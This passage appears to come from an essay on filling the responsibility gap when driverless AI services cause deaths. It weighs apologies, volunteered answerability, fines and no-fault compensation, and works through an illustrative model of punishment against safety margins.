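Apologies may do more to answer the demand. Mulligan cites a book by Jennifer Robbennolt and Valerie Hans, in which many claimants said they would not have sued if the other person had apologised. People may misjudge what would have satisfied them, but Robbennolt also tested the idea in an experiment, *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003). Participants imagined that a cyclist had injured them and offered to cover their costs. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and accepted responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist expressed only sympathy.

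That is awkward for a careful company, which can honestly offer only sympathy. Accepting a settlement also doesn't mean giving up the wish to punish, and nobody in the story died. Ungless and colleagues cite research suggesting that an effective attempt to repair the harm can reduce the desire to punish a machine. They add that people may become abusive if the machine makes no such attempt or if they reject the attempt it makes.

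In *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI, either in advance or after it happens. He compares taking responsibility in this way to giving consent, which can change what others may do to the person who gives it. An answerable person owes the victims an explanation and a serious response, but does not become guilty by volunteering. Kiener rejects the proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a commander accept blame and punishment in advance.

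After a fatal crash, an executive could meet the family, explain the error, promise to report on the repair and answer their questions for as long as they wanted. This would give the family someone to confront in place of the missing driver. It might still disappoint people who want someone to suffer. Kiener offers a philosophical argument for it rather than an experiment. It is also fair only if the executive really volunteers, because a company that assigns the task to a frightened junior manager has created another fall guy.

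### How the arrangements compare

The answers in the table are judgments. Those about whether people would accept the target are the least certain, because most experiments have measured blame or the wish to punish, not satisfaction with a particular law.

| Arrangement | Would people accept the target? | Does it reward safety? | Is it fair? | Could it keep safer AI out of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
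| Punish the AI | Some would | Very little | Not to innocent owners | Unlikely |
| Punish an executive whatever they did | Probably | Somewhat | No | Likely |
| Punish executives who hide dangers | Very probably | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Punish a human overseer | Sometimes | Very little | Only if they could have prevented the harm | Unlikely |
| Fine the company or award punitive damages | Possibly | Yes, if based on conduct | Yes, if the company did wrong | Yes, if the sums are large |
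| Suspend the service | Probably | Yes, if it ends with a repair | Yes, if the danger is real | Yes |
| Compensate without fault | It provides none | Yes, if safer companies pay less | Yes | Unlikely |
| Investigate independently | It may identify one | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Apologise or volunteer to answer | They may accept someone to confront | Somewhat | Yes, if voluntary | Unlikely |

A city could combine these arrangements. It could pay every family without requiring proof of fault, investigate every death independently, and prosecute when the evidence points to concealment or recklessness. People would then be punished only if they were culpable. If residents wanted punishment more often, the city would have to decide how far to go in meeting that demand.

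### How much punishment a safer service can bear

In the safety margin model, suppose that an early driverless service would kill 80 people a year in the hypothetical city, rather than 40. That would still be 20 fewer deaths than the 100 caused by human drivers. Courts punish someone for half of the human-caused deaths, and residents count an unpunished death twice as heavily as a punished one (p = 0.5 and r = 1). The total weight is then the number of deaths plus the number of unpunished deaths.

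Human driving has a weight of 100 + 50 = 150. If courts punish nobody for the driverless deaths, the service has a weight of 80 + 80 = 160, and residents reject it because they require it to be 25% safer and it is only 20% safer. If courts punish the company for 10 of the 80 deaths, the weight falls to 80 + 70 = 150. The required margin drops to 20%, and residents accept the service.

Now suppose the company makes a profit of $160 million a year before penalties, or 2 cents a mile, and leaves the city if it starts losing money.

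| Deaths punished each year | Penalty per punished death | Total penalties | Required safety margin | Result | Road deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $0 | 25% | Residents reject the service | 100 |
| 10 | $5 million | $50 million | 20% | The service operates | 80 |
| 40 | $5 million | $200 million | 0% | The company leaves | 100 |
| 10 | $20 million | $200 million | 20% | The company leaves | 100 |

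Punishing 40 deaths eliminates the required margin but also ends the service, so the 20 people whom the cars would have saved each year die. If the penalty is above $16 million per death, no amount of punishment works, because the 10 penalties that residents require would cost more than the company's whole profit.

This example uses invented figures and the assumption that a small penalty would satisfy residents as well as a large one. If residents thought $5 million was trivial, the city might find no penalty that both satisfied them and allowed the service to continue. The example also leaves out the possibility that penalties could make the company improve its cars.

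The fairness problem remains even when the company can afford the penalties. Suppose that only 4 of the 80 deaths result from wrongdoing. A fair court would punish the company for those 4, leaving a weight of 80 + 76 = 156, and residents would still reject the service. The city could get them to accept it by also punishing the company for 6 blameless deaths. Or the company could prevent 3 of the blameless deaths, which would bring the weight to 77 + 73 = 150 without punishing anyone unfairly.
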